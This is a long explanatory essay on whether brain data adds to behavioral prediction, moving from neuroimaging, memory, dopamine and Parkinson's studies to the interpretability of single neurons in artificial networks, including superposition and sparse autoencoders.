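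Ooi and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. With N people scanned for T minutes each, one part is proportional to 1/N and the other to 1/(NT). Longer scans reduce only the second part, because they measure each brain more precisely but add no more examples to learn from. Since recruiting each person also costs money, scans of about 30 minutes were usually the best value, achieving the same accuracy as 10-minute scans at 22% lower total cost.

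These replies show that researchers can get reliable results with fewer people or less money than Marek and colleagues implied. But reliable predictions can still be imprecise. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variance, and on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, it reduces the typical error from 15 points to 13.4. Cognitive ability was also the trait that scans predicted best. The link between brain and personality seems harder to establish. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* describes difficulties in reproducing an earlier result and urges caution about the statistics, but does not conclude that no link exists.

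Scans are much better at distinguishing between states of the same person. Spisak and colleagues cite a pattern of brain activity for physical pain that researchers identified in as few as 20 people and later tested in more than 600 people from 20 other studies. The average difference between states was 2.3 standard deviations, far larger than any difference linked to a trait. Comparing people with themselves removes the many differences between brains that are unrelated to pain. The experimenters also cause the pain, just as they chose the direction of the dots for the monkeys. People can usually say whether something hurts, so a measure like this would add most when a patient can't answer.

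### Scans compared with questionnaires

To measure how much brain scans improve prediction beyond questionnaires, researchers have to test both on the same people. Several teams have done this with data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows more than 11,000 American children and supplied the main data for Marek and colleagues.

*Prediction of mental health risk in adolescents* (2025) trained neural networks to predict which children would move into the group at highest psychiatric risk in the following year. The networks were scored by AUC, the statistic used to calculate choice probability. Here it is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a child who later moves into that group than to one who doesn't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model based on current symptoms scored 0.84. A model that ignored symptoms and used only possible causes, such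 as poor sleep, bad experiences and family history, scored 0.75. Adding brain scans did not improve the predictions.

In *Predicting the onset of mental health problems in adolescents*, Hou, Mortel and colleagues (2025) took on a harder task. They started with children who had no clinically relevant problems and tried to predict which of them would develop any of six kinds of problem, such as anxiety, within two years. Predictions from a questionnaire filled in by parents scored 0.71 to 0.87, while predictions from brain scans alone scored below 0.6. Combining all the data generally did no better than using the questionnaire alone. For each kind of problem, adding up the parents' answers to between 10 and 29 of the questionnaire's 119 questions worked as well as a more elaborate model.

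The comparison favors the questionnaire, because Hou and colleagues used later answers to the same questionnaire to decide which children had developed a problem. A parent who tends to notice or exaggerate difficulties will do so both times. The questions that predicted a problem overlapped little with those that defined it, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. The scans were also at a disadvantage because the models had to choose among more than 50,000 measures, most of them from scans, with only a few hundred children in each group.

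A third analysis of the same study, *Mapping multimodal risk factors to mental health outcomes* (2025), found that social conflict was the best predictor, especially fighting in the family and damage to a child's reputation among peers. Brain scan measures were consistently the least informative. Even the best models explained no more than 40% of the variation between children, which left much that the scans could have explained but did not. The three results agree, but they are not independent tests because they come from the same children.

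*Population modeling with machine learning can enhance measures of mental health* (Dadi, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison with British adults, using brain scans and 86 self-reported facts. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, adding the scans produced a small but statistically significant improvement in predictions from facts such as education. For neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, the scans did not systematically improve predictions from what people said about their moods. This comparison also favors self-report, since questions about mood resemble those that define neuroticism.

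Scans clearly helped predict one target in this study, age, which the best models estimated to within about four years. So the scans contained plenty of information about the person, but the easiest part to extract was something usually known without a scan. Researchers are interested in brain age mainly because of the errors in these estimates. A brain that looks older than the person's actual age can be a sign of disease that the person may not know about.

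### Patients and crowds

Brain data have more room to help where questionnaires predict badly, such as in predicting whether a drug will ease someone's depression. Long, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Brain magnetic resonance imaging outperforms clinical severity ratings*, pooled studies that had tried to predict how patients with depression would respond to treatment. Predictions from scans were more accurate than those from severity ratings. But they pooled the scan studies and the severity-rating studies separately, so part of the difference in accuracy could come from differences between the two groups of patients.

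Direct comparisons within one group of patients are less encouraging. In two such studies, brain scans removed little of the uncertainty that everyday psychology left about who would improve. *Prediction of depression treatment outcome from multimodal data* is based on 192 adults who took the antidepressant escitalopram. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy among patients who respond and its accuracy among those who don't, so guessing scores 0.5. Models using only one kind of data (clinical, brain or blood) averaged 0.54, and models combining all three averaged 0.57. In *Individual-Level Prediction of Exposure Therapy Outcome Using Structural and Functional MRI Data*, which followed 190 patients being treated for a fear of spiders, questionnaires and most brain measures did no better than chance, although the variability of the scan signal reached 0.63.

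Scans added more in *A comparison of clinical, lesion-based and connectome-based models of post-stroke depression*. Clinical information, such as sex, cognitive impairment and patients' own early reports of depression, explained 23% of the variation in later depression. No model based only on scans did better, and most explained less than 10%. Combining the scans with the clinical information raised the figure to 32%. This fits the pattern of the hypothetical hospital ward, because these patients' brains were damaged in different places and their beliefs and circumstances did not reveal where.

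Surprisingly, brain data from a small group can help forecast what a crowd will do. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Each person's own choices could be predicted from activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of reward, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Of the two, only nucleus accumbens activity also forecast which projects would succeed on the website weeks later.

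*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) tested the idea again, using brain data from a few dozen people to forecast the choices of much larger groups online. When 2,956 people chose crowdfunding projects, the scanned group's choices explained 10% of the variation in the projects' popularity, activity in the two brain regions explained 25%, and choices and brain activity together explained 31%. When 992 people chose videos, the scanned group's choices explained less than 1% of the variation, and adding brain activity raised this to 23%.

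Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing the value a person places on an option into a part that most people share and a part peculiar to that person:

value = shared part + personal part

On their account, the first emotional reaction appears in the nucleus accumbens and is mostly shared across people. Memories and other considerations enter later, through the medial prefrontal cortex, and differ more between people. Choices depend on both, so those of a small or unusual group are a poor guide to what others will choose. Consistent with this account, people in the scanner resembled one another more in their nucleus accumbens activity than in their prefrontal activity. When the online group differed from them in traits such as age and income, their choices became a worse guide to that group's choices, but their nucleus accumbens activity was no worse a guide than before.

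The result is a good reason to reject the claim that brain data never add to a forecast. It is less of a problem for premise 3, because the forecasts predict which project a crowd will prefer, not what any one person will do. The percentages are also probably too high, since Genevsky and colleagues tested their models on the same few dozen projects and videos they had fitted them to. And the brain data were compared with a weak alternative. A company that wants to know what people online will choose can ask a hundred of them for less than it costs to scan thirty.

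*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (2026) used electrodes on the scalp instead of scans. As viewers watched entrepreneurs' pitches, the balance of activity between the left and right sides of their foreheads had a reported correlation of 0.66 with the money raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. However, the reported statistics imply that there were only about 14 pitches, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 for the brain signal and from −0.1 to 0.8 for the viewers' predictions. The study therefore can't show which is the better predictor.

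### Centaur, a model trained on behavior

If it is so hard to show that brain scans improve predictions, researchers might do better by collecting more behavioral data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The data cover more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, in tasks such as gambling, memory tests and learning by trial and error. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

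Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of the training, and compared it with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur predicted better in nearly every experiment. The typical probability given to the person's choice was about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the psychologists' models (average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44 and 0.56). Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for instance by replacing spaceships with flying carpets, and on some tasks unlike those it was trained on.

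Centaur's success without brain data supports the view that one can predict people well from behavior and context. It is weaker support for everyday psychology, because Centaur makes its predictions with billions of weights rather than a short list of beliefs and desires. The choices it predicts also come from laboratory experiments, where people often choose many times in a row and the model's input includes their earlier answers.

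The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur predicts people's choices without working the way people do. When they tested its short-term memory, it could repeat 256 digits, while most people can manage about seven. Centaur had learned to predict people within the range of the experiments it was trained on, and its training didn't require it to have human limits. Psychologists will therefore learn little from it about why people can remember only a few digits.

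Binz and colleagues partly answer this by using the forecasts to improve an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using the ratings of several experts. The researchers started with a simple rule for how people did this and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the rule did not. Those choices had to contain some regularity that the rule had missed. By studying them, the researchers arrived at a new rule that combined two simple strategies, predicted about as well as Centaur and was short enough to understand. They still had to find the explanation themselves, but they used Centaur to identify which choices to study and to see how much was left to explain.

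### H.M. and the kinds of memory

The studies so far have mostly tried to predict the behavior of healthy people, where the skeptical argument is strongest. Brain findings have been more useful for explanation and treatment, and the best-known case began with an operation that went wrong.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison (known as H.M. until his death in 2008), a 27-year-old man whose epilepsy had become so severe that he couldn't work. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe. The seizures became less frequent, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. He greeted people he had met many times as if they were strangers.

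The psychologist Brenda Milner found that H.M. had normal intelligence, remembered a good deal from before his operation, and could keep a short number in mind for as long as he kept repeating it. Holding something in mind must therefore differ from storing it. In 1957 Scoville and Milner compared him with nine other patients who had undergone similar operations. The patients had serious memory problems only if the surgeon had removed part of the hippocampus, so his memory loss was not a general effect of brain surgery.

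Milner then asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Most people are clumsy at this at first and improve with practice. H.M. also improved over three days, although each day he did not remember trying it before. Whatever he used to learn the skill had survived the operation.

This result alone did not prove that there are two kinds of memory. Learning a skill might be easier than remembering an event, so a weakened memory could still manage the first but not the second. Stronger evidence came from patients with the opposite problem. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues gave people a game of forecasting the weather from cards that were only loosely linked to it, which most players get better at by gradually picking up habits. Patients with amnesia improved at a normal rate early in the game but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's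 disease, which affects different brain structures, remembered the session well but did not improve. A single memory system that was merely stronger or weaker could not produce both patterns.

Much of the evidence in H.M.'s case is behavioral, and a psychologist who knew nothing about the hippocampus could have discovered that he learned to trace stars. People already distinguish knowing how to ride a bicycle from knowing that Paris is in France, but hardly anyone would have guessed from this that a person could practice a skill for days and remember none of the practice. The damage separated abilities that normally occur together, and the anatomy showed which other patients would have the same problem. Scoville warned other surgeons not to repeat the operation.

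H.M. also shows that premise 3 assumes an intact memory. If he had read the message about Room 12, he would have understood it and might have wanted to go, but he would have forgotten it long before two o'clock. A forecast based on that belief and desire would therefore have been right about a healthy colleague and wrong about him. Anyone would have noticed the problem after a few minutes of conversation, so neural data were needed much more to explain his failure than to predict it.

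### Dopamine and prediction error

Psychologists had the theory that learning depends on surprise before anyone had the dopamine recordings. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock was coming. He then presented the noise and a light together before each shock. When he later tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it, even though a shock had followed it every time. Pairing two events is therefore not enough for an animal to link them. Kamin suggested that the rats had learned nothing about the light because they already expected the shock when they heard the noise, so it did not surprise them.

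In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation. If V is how strongly an animal expects an outcome, given all the signals present, and λ is the outcome it gets, then after each trial the strength of each signal changes by:

ΔV = α(λ − V)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.2 and the outcome counts as 1. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 and V rises to 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8, and V rises to 0.36. After 20 trials V is about 0.99. If the light now joins the noise, the error is only 0.01 and the light gains a strength of 0.002, so the equation reproduces what Kamin found.

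Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, extended the idea in the 1980s to predictions that change from moment to moment. In their version, called temporal-difference learning, the error is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) and V(next) are the rewards expected before and after this moment, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose for simplicity that γ is 1 and that an animal has learned that a tone always precedes one drop of juice. When the tone sounds unexpectedly, the expected reward rises from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. When the juice arrives, r is 1 but the animal already expected it, so δ is 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ is −1.

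Around the same time, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues were recording from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' brains. The neurons fired a burst when juice arrived without warning. After the monkeys learned that a signal came first, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the experimenters withheld the juice, firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognized the pattern as δ, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the match in a 1997 paper.

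This match is still a correlation, and the microchip's transistors showed that correlations can mislead. But the theory also made predictions that could have failed. In 2001 Schultz's group repeated Kamin's design with monkeys and juice, and the dopamine neurons barely responded to the redundant signal. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues gave rats a redundant signal, as Kamin had, and used light to make dopamine neurons fire when the expected reward arrived. The rats learned about the signal they would otherwise have ignored, as they should if dopamine supplies the missing error.

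The theory also led to a new prediction about people. In 2004, Michael Frank and colleagues reasoned that patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, should have trouble learning from good outcomes, and that drugs such as L-DOPA should reverse the pattern by masking the dips in dopamine that follow bad outcomes. They found that patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and patients on medication did the opposite. A doctor could use the theory to predict from a patient's prescriptions which kind of outcome the patient will learn from better, without recording from any neurons.

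Researchers have since used recordings to extend the original equation. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard reported that some dopamine neurons in mice respond as if they expected a large reward and others as if they expected a small one. Together, these neurons could represent a range of possible rewards and not just the average. The account is still contested. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that some dopamine signals fit better with a theory in which animals look back from a reward to find its likely causes. Both sides use neural recordings to decide between theories of how animals learn, because behavior alone has not settled the question.

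### Stimulating the brain in Parkinson's disease

The clearest practical success is treating Parkinson's disease with electricity. In 1982, several young drug users in California suddenly became almost unable to move after injecting a badly made synthetic opioid. Doctors traced their condition to a contaminant called MPTP, which destroys dopamine neurons. Researchers could then use MPTP to produce the symptoms in monkeys and look for their cause in the brain.

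In the affected monkeys, neurons in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, were far too active. In 1990 Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong destroyed this structure in monkeys that had received MPTP, and the animals began to move much more normally. Destroying tissue in patients is risky. But the surgeon Alim-Louis Benabid in Grenoble had noticed during operations that rapid electrical pulses, which can be adjusted or switched off, could stop a tremor much as destroying tissue did. In the early 1990s his team implanted electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus of patients with severe Parkinson's disease, and their movement improved.

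Günther Deuschl and colleagues tested the treatment in a trial published in 2006. They paired 156 patients and randomly chose one patient in each pair to have the operation, while the other continued with drugs alone. After six months, in 50 of the 78 pairs, the patient with the implant had improved more in quality of life, and in 55 pairs, that patient had improved more in movement. The operation also had serious risks, and one patient died of a brain hemorrhage.

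Researchers still disagree about exactly how the pulses work, but stimulation does not seem to simply silence the nucleus, as a lesion would. The treatment works anyway, and it was found without decoding what any single neuron represented. Everyday psychology provided no alternative. The patients already wanted to move and believed they could get up if their bodies responded, and changing those beliefs would not have cured them.

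In H.M. and in people with Parkinson's disease, the usual link between what people want and what they do had broken. Dopamine theory applies to healthy brains too, but its strongest evidence comes from experiments that altered dopamine neurons or from patients who lacked them. All three cases involve parts larger than a single neuron: a region, a nucleus, or a population of cells that mostly send similar signals, so that researchers can learn a lot about the rest by recording from a few. Marek and colleagues likewise contrast the tiny correlations between scans and traits with the much larger effects of lesions and treatments.

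### Mirror neurons

In 2000 the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran predicted that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA did for biology. These cells respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers inferred that monkeys understand others' actions by simulating them, then that people understand one another in the same way, and then that a fault in the system could explain autism. The recordings showed only how the cells respond, and each of these inferences needed its own evidence.

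Eronen and Bringmann add that mirror neurons look and develop like their neighbors. Researchers identify them only by when they fire, and many of them also fire to some extent in other situations. Eronen and Bringmann think it is a mistake to try to explain autism or empathy from such cells before psychologists have clearly described what autism and empathy involve. In 2010, Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded from single neurons in 21 patients awaiting surgery for epilepsy and found some that responded both to performing an action and to seeing it. The study established that people have such cells, but not what the cells do.

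Defenders of the research accept some of this. Luca Bonini, another Parma researcher, wrote in 2017 that a neuron that fires during grasping does not necessarily help control grasping, and that its role depends on where it is and what it connects to. In 2022 Bonini, Vittorio Gallese and colleagues argued that the early picture was too simple but the discovery was sound. They think several types of cell, in many brain areas and in species from birds to humans, link an animal's own actions and emotions to those of others. They also cite practical results, such as therapies in which stroke patients watch an action before practicing it.

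This is a reasonable defense of the cells but a much weaker defense of the original claims. A therapy can help whether or not mirror neurons are the reason, and a mechanism spread over many kinds of cell is no longer the simple explanation of empathy that made the discovery famous. In a review published the same year, Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that mirror neurons probably help people tell similar body movements apart and copy them. They found little evidence that the cells help people work out what others intend, and no good evidence that a fault in them causes autism.

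## What single neurons represent in artificial networks

The early claims about mirror neurons went beyond the evidence partly because researchers could record when a cell fired but could rarely trace its connections or test what happened without it. Researchers who study artificial networks can do both for every neuron in a model, but in late 2026 they still disagreed about what a typical neuron represents.

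### What researchers can do with a model but not with a brain

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who helped start the detailed study of single neurons in image-recognition networks, lists ways this work is easier than neuroscience. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of pictures, without noise, and return later to exactly the same neurons. The model's file also contains the strength of every connection, but even with the fly's connectome, Lappalainen and colleagues had to find hundreds of missing values through training.

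Image networks also often have far fewer distinct neurons to study than brains do. They usually apply the same small detector at every position in the picture, so researchers only have to understand it once. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

Full access to an artificial network makes it easier to tell causes from correlations. A neuron that fires for pictures of dog heads might be detecting the whole head, or just an ear or a patch of fur. To find out, researchers can start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the neuron's activation, a method called feature visualization. If only an ear appears, the neuron is probably detecting ears. Researchers can also switch neurons off, which is called ablation. In one experiment that Olah cites,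 ablating certain neurons removed trees from the pictures a network generated. In another, ablation left a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy but didn't affect its other skills.

The *Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment that no neuroscientist could run on a person. It pushed each of a language model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and each time asked the model who it was. About 4% of the 884,736 replies described someone or something other than an AI.

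Different laboratories can study the same network, so one team can check another's claim about a particular neuron, which is impossible with a brain that only one team has recorded. Checking a claim this way requires the model's weights. The companies with the most capable models keep theirs private, so most outside researchers work with weaker models.

These differences count most directly against premise 5 of the skeptical argument, that a model's internals add as little as a person's neurons do. Brain recordings are not worth making partly because they are so expensive. A model has to compute its activations to produce an answer, so reading them takes little extra computation, and even a small improvement in a forecast might justify it. The case for intervening on a model's internals is stronger than the case for using them in forecasts.

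Premise 3 is unaffected, because whether detail makes a difference once the higher-level facts are fixed does not depend on how easily someone can read the detail. Complete access to the 6502 chip also did not make its workings obvious. Premise 2, that others can learn the relevant facts by watching, listening and asking, becomes easier to satisfy in one respect. A researcher can put a question to a thousand fresh copies of a model, changing one word each time, without the earlier versions affecting later answers. Behavioral evidence therefore becomes easier to gather, as internal evidence does, and internal evidence must still add something to the behavioral evidence.

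### Cat faces, car fronts and superposition

An activation helps to explain a model only if someone knows what it represents. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that many neurons in InceptionV1, which Google had built in 2014, responded to recognizable things such as curves or dog heads. Others were puzzling, and the most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that because of such neurons, a single neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network.

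The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* explored this in networks small enough to analyze completely. In one arrangement, two neurons represented five features.

Suppose the first neuron's activation is a horizontal coordinate and the second's is a vertical one, and that both can be negative. Two features could have an axis each. Five features can share the two neurons if they point in directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon seen from its center. Numbering the features from 0 to 4, the direction of feature k is:

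d(k) = (cos 72k°, sin 72k°)

When several features are present, their arrows add up. To read off feature k, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of d(k) and adds the two results. If only feature 0 is present, with a strength of 1, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees and measures how much neighboring features overlap. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 0, the only feature present, and zero for the rest.

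The first neuron has an activation of 1 for feature 0, 0.31 for features 1 and 4, and −0.81 for features 2 and 3. Viewed alone, it seems to respond to three unrelated things, although the two neurons together separate all five features.

Using fewer neurons causes an error when features 0 and 2 are present together. Each then has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 1, which lies between them and is absent, has a reading of 0.62. After the subtraction, only feature 1 is left. Superposition therefore works only if features are rare. If each of the five is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, some pair of non-neighboring features will occur together in only about one input in 2,000.

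In a larger layer, with 4,096 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The layer could therefore hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference, as long as few are present at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are hidden in combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and then uses f to produce a copy of x, written x̂:

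f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature in the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many inputs, with the columns of D held at a fixed length:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it penalizes descriptions that use many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

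The pentagon shows why this can work. If only feature 1 is present, the two activations are 0.31 and 0.95. A dictionary that contains the five pentagon directions can describe them with a single entry of strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary that lists the two neurons needs two entries, with strengths 0.31 and 0.95, for a penalty of 1.26λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so the penalty favors the pentagon dictionary.

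The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to a false description. When features 0 and 2 are present together, their arrows add up to 0.62 times the arrow for feature 1. The penalty is 2λ for the true description and 0.62λ for the false one, so the autoencoder will tend to represent the input as feature 1. The autoencoder works best when few features are present together, which is also when superposition works well.

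In the 2023 study, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the network with the cat-and-car neuron and found curve detectors that nobody had identified among its individual neurons.

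Confidence in the feature dictionaries that sparse autoencoders produce then faded. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams produced different dictionaries from the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. For example, a feature labeled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Sparse autoencoders can even score well on some common measures when trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A tidy dictionary of features is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them.

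### Grandmother cells, mixed selectivity and sparse coding

Neuroscientists had already debated whether any single cell is as specific as the grandmother cell Marr imagined. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, recording from patients with epilepsy, found a neuron that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found a similar neuron in an artificial network trained on images and captions. It responded to pictures of Spider-Man, pictures of spiders and the word "spider".

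Neither neuron is a true grandmother cell, but the human neuron is easier to mistake for one because there is less evidence about it. The patients saw only about a hundred pictures in a session. If each neuron responded to just one of the thousands of people a patient can recognize, the team would have been very unlikely to find that person with so few pictures, so the neurons probably respond to other things as well. One neuron that seemed specific to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Similarly, researchers who tested InceptionV1 on a hundred pictures that included cats but no cars would have reported a cat neuron. Single neurons in brains may therefore look more specific than those in artificial networks partly because researchers have tested them on far fewer images.

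Mixed selectivity looks more like polysemanticity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex responded to combinations of things the animals had to remember, such as which object they had seen and what kind of test was coming. Suppose that a and b are each 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and that the animal should act when exactly one of them holds. No weighted sum of a and b, compared with a threshold, can give the right answer in all four cases. Adding a neuron that fires only when both conditions hold, with activation ab, makes it easy:

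a + b − 2ab

This equals 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the monkeys made mistakes, the combinations were harder to read from the recordings, which suggests that the mixing helped the monkeys.

Mixed selectivity resembles superposition but serves a different purpose. It uses extra neurons to make more combinations easy to read, whereas superposition saves neurons and creates unwanted overlap between features that later stages have to filter out. A neuron that responds to two things could be an example of either, and its tuning curve is not enough to tell which.

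Sparse coding is the closest of the three comparisons, since sparse autoencoders descend from it. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a few entries at a time, using a penalty much like the one above. The entries they found were short, slanted edges, much like the patterns that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues that a neural network trained to classify things recovers the features underlying its data, though it may stretch and blend them, and that sparse coding can then separate them.

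But Olshausen and Field proposed that the brain's own neurons are the dictionary, and they could compare its entries with cells that others had recorded. A sparse autoencoder's entries belong to a second network that researchers add to the model. Jonas and Kording had an independent list of the microchip's signals, but nobody has such a list of the model's true features to check the entries against.

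### The return to single neurons

Most of the field nevertheless accepted that neurons were the wrong unit. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on the 2020 study of InceptionV1 and had helped persuade others that superposition was the problem.

In his new account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. This description makes predictions, although after-the-fact descriptions like it are easy to invent. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. The new description does not make the earlier one false. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge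 Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that are related to its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training could easily think the grouping arbitrary. Another neuron mostly fired on "pr", but also on strings of apparently random characters and on some Bengali text. The strings were encoded web addresses containing words that begin with "pr", and the Bengali text also contained such words when he translated it.

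The essay also reinterprets a circuit from the 2020 study, in which a car detector fed into a group of neurons for dogs. Researchers had thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons for later parts to read back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, so the circuit lacks the later reading step that makes superposition useful in the pentagon.

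His most striking evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with newer techniques that help deep networks learn. The number of neurons and the training data stayed the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new one. If the original neurons were hard to interpret because the network had too few of them for its features, changing its design should not have helped so much. In smaller versions, the neurons were still interpretable but covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This is a good argument about one family of image networks, but it may not apply to language models, which have to deal with far more subjects than an image classifier with a fixed list of categories.

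### From 1.7% to 90%

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, even by their most generous measure.

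As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in the newsletter thezvi, the two figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and count different things. In many current models, a neuron passes one weighted sum of its inputs through a function that turns negative values into roughly zero, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. A neuron that was strongly positive for boats and strongly negative for tax law would count as two poles that each respond to one subject, although the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated subjects.

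The tests differ even more. In the 2023 project, one AI model wrote a description of a neuron, and a simulation used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a set of texts. A neuron was among the 1.7% if the predictions correlated above 0.7 with its real activations, which means they accounted for about half the variance. In the 2026 audit, a neuron passes if its strong activations have one main subject. A neuron can pass the second test and fail the first. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Someone predicting its activations from the word "Titanic" would miss these weaker responses.

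A comparison on the same model is more informative. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%. The looser standard could still explain it, and these figures don't separate the effect of that standard from the effect of better tools.

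Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its own examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata puts little weight on the percentage, which he agrees depends on what counts as one thing. He cares more about why things share a neuron, since related meanings are much less of an obstacle than arbitrary ones.

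### Testing the descriptions

One way to avoid arguing over what counts as a single meaning is to test whether a neuron's description predicts when it fires. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each word or word fragment. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using that description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a description that mentions only American states might still pass, because most random passages have nothing to do with either.

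A more demanding test replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions of the next word slightly worse. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. That last result is hard to explain if the descriptions were invented afterward to fit a few examples.

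Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, while some are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions of neurons are best for strong activations, which matter most to the model's predictions. When they set the weakest 92% of activations to zero for each prediction, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

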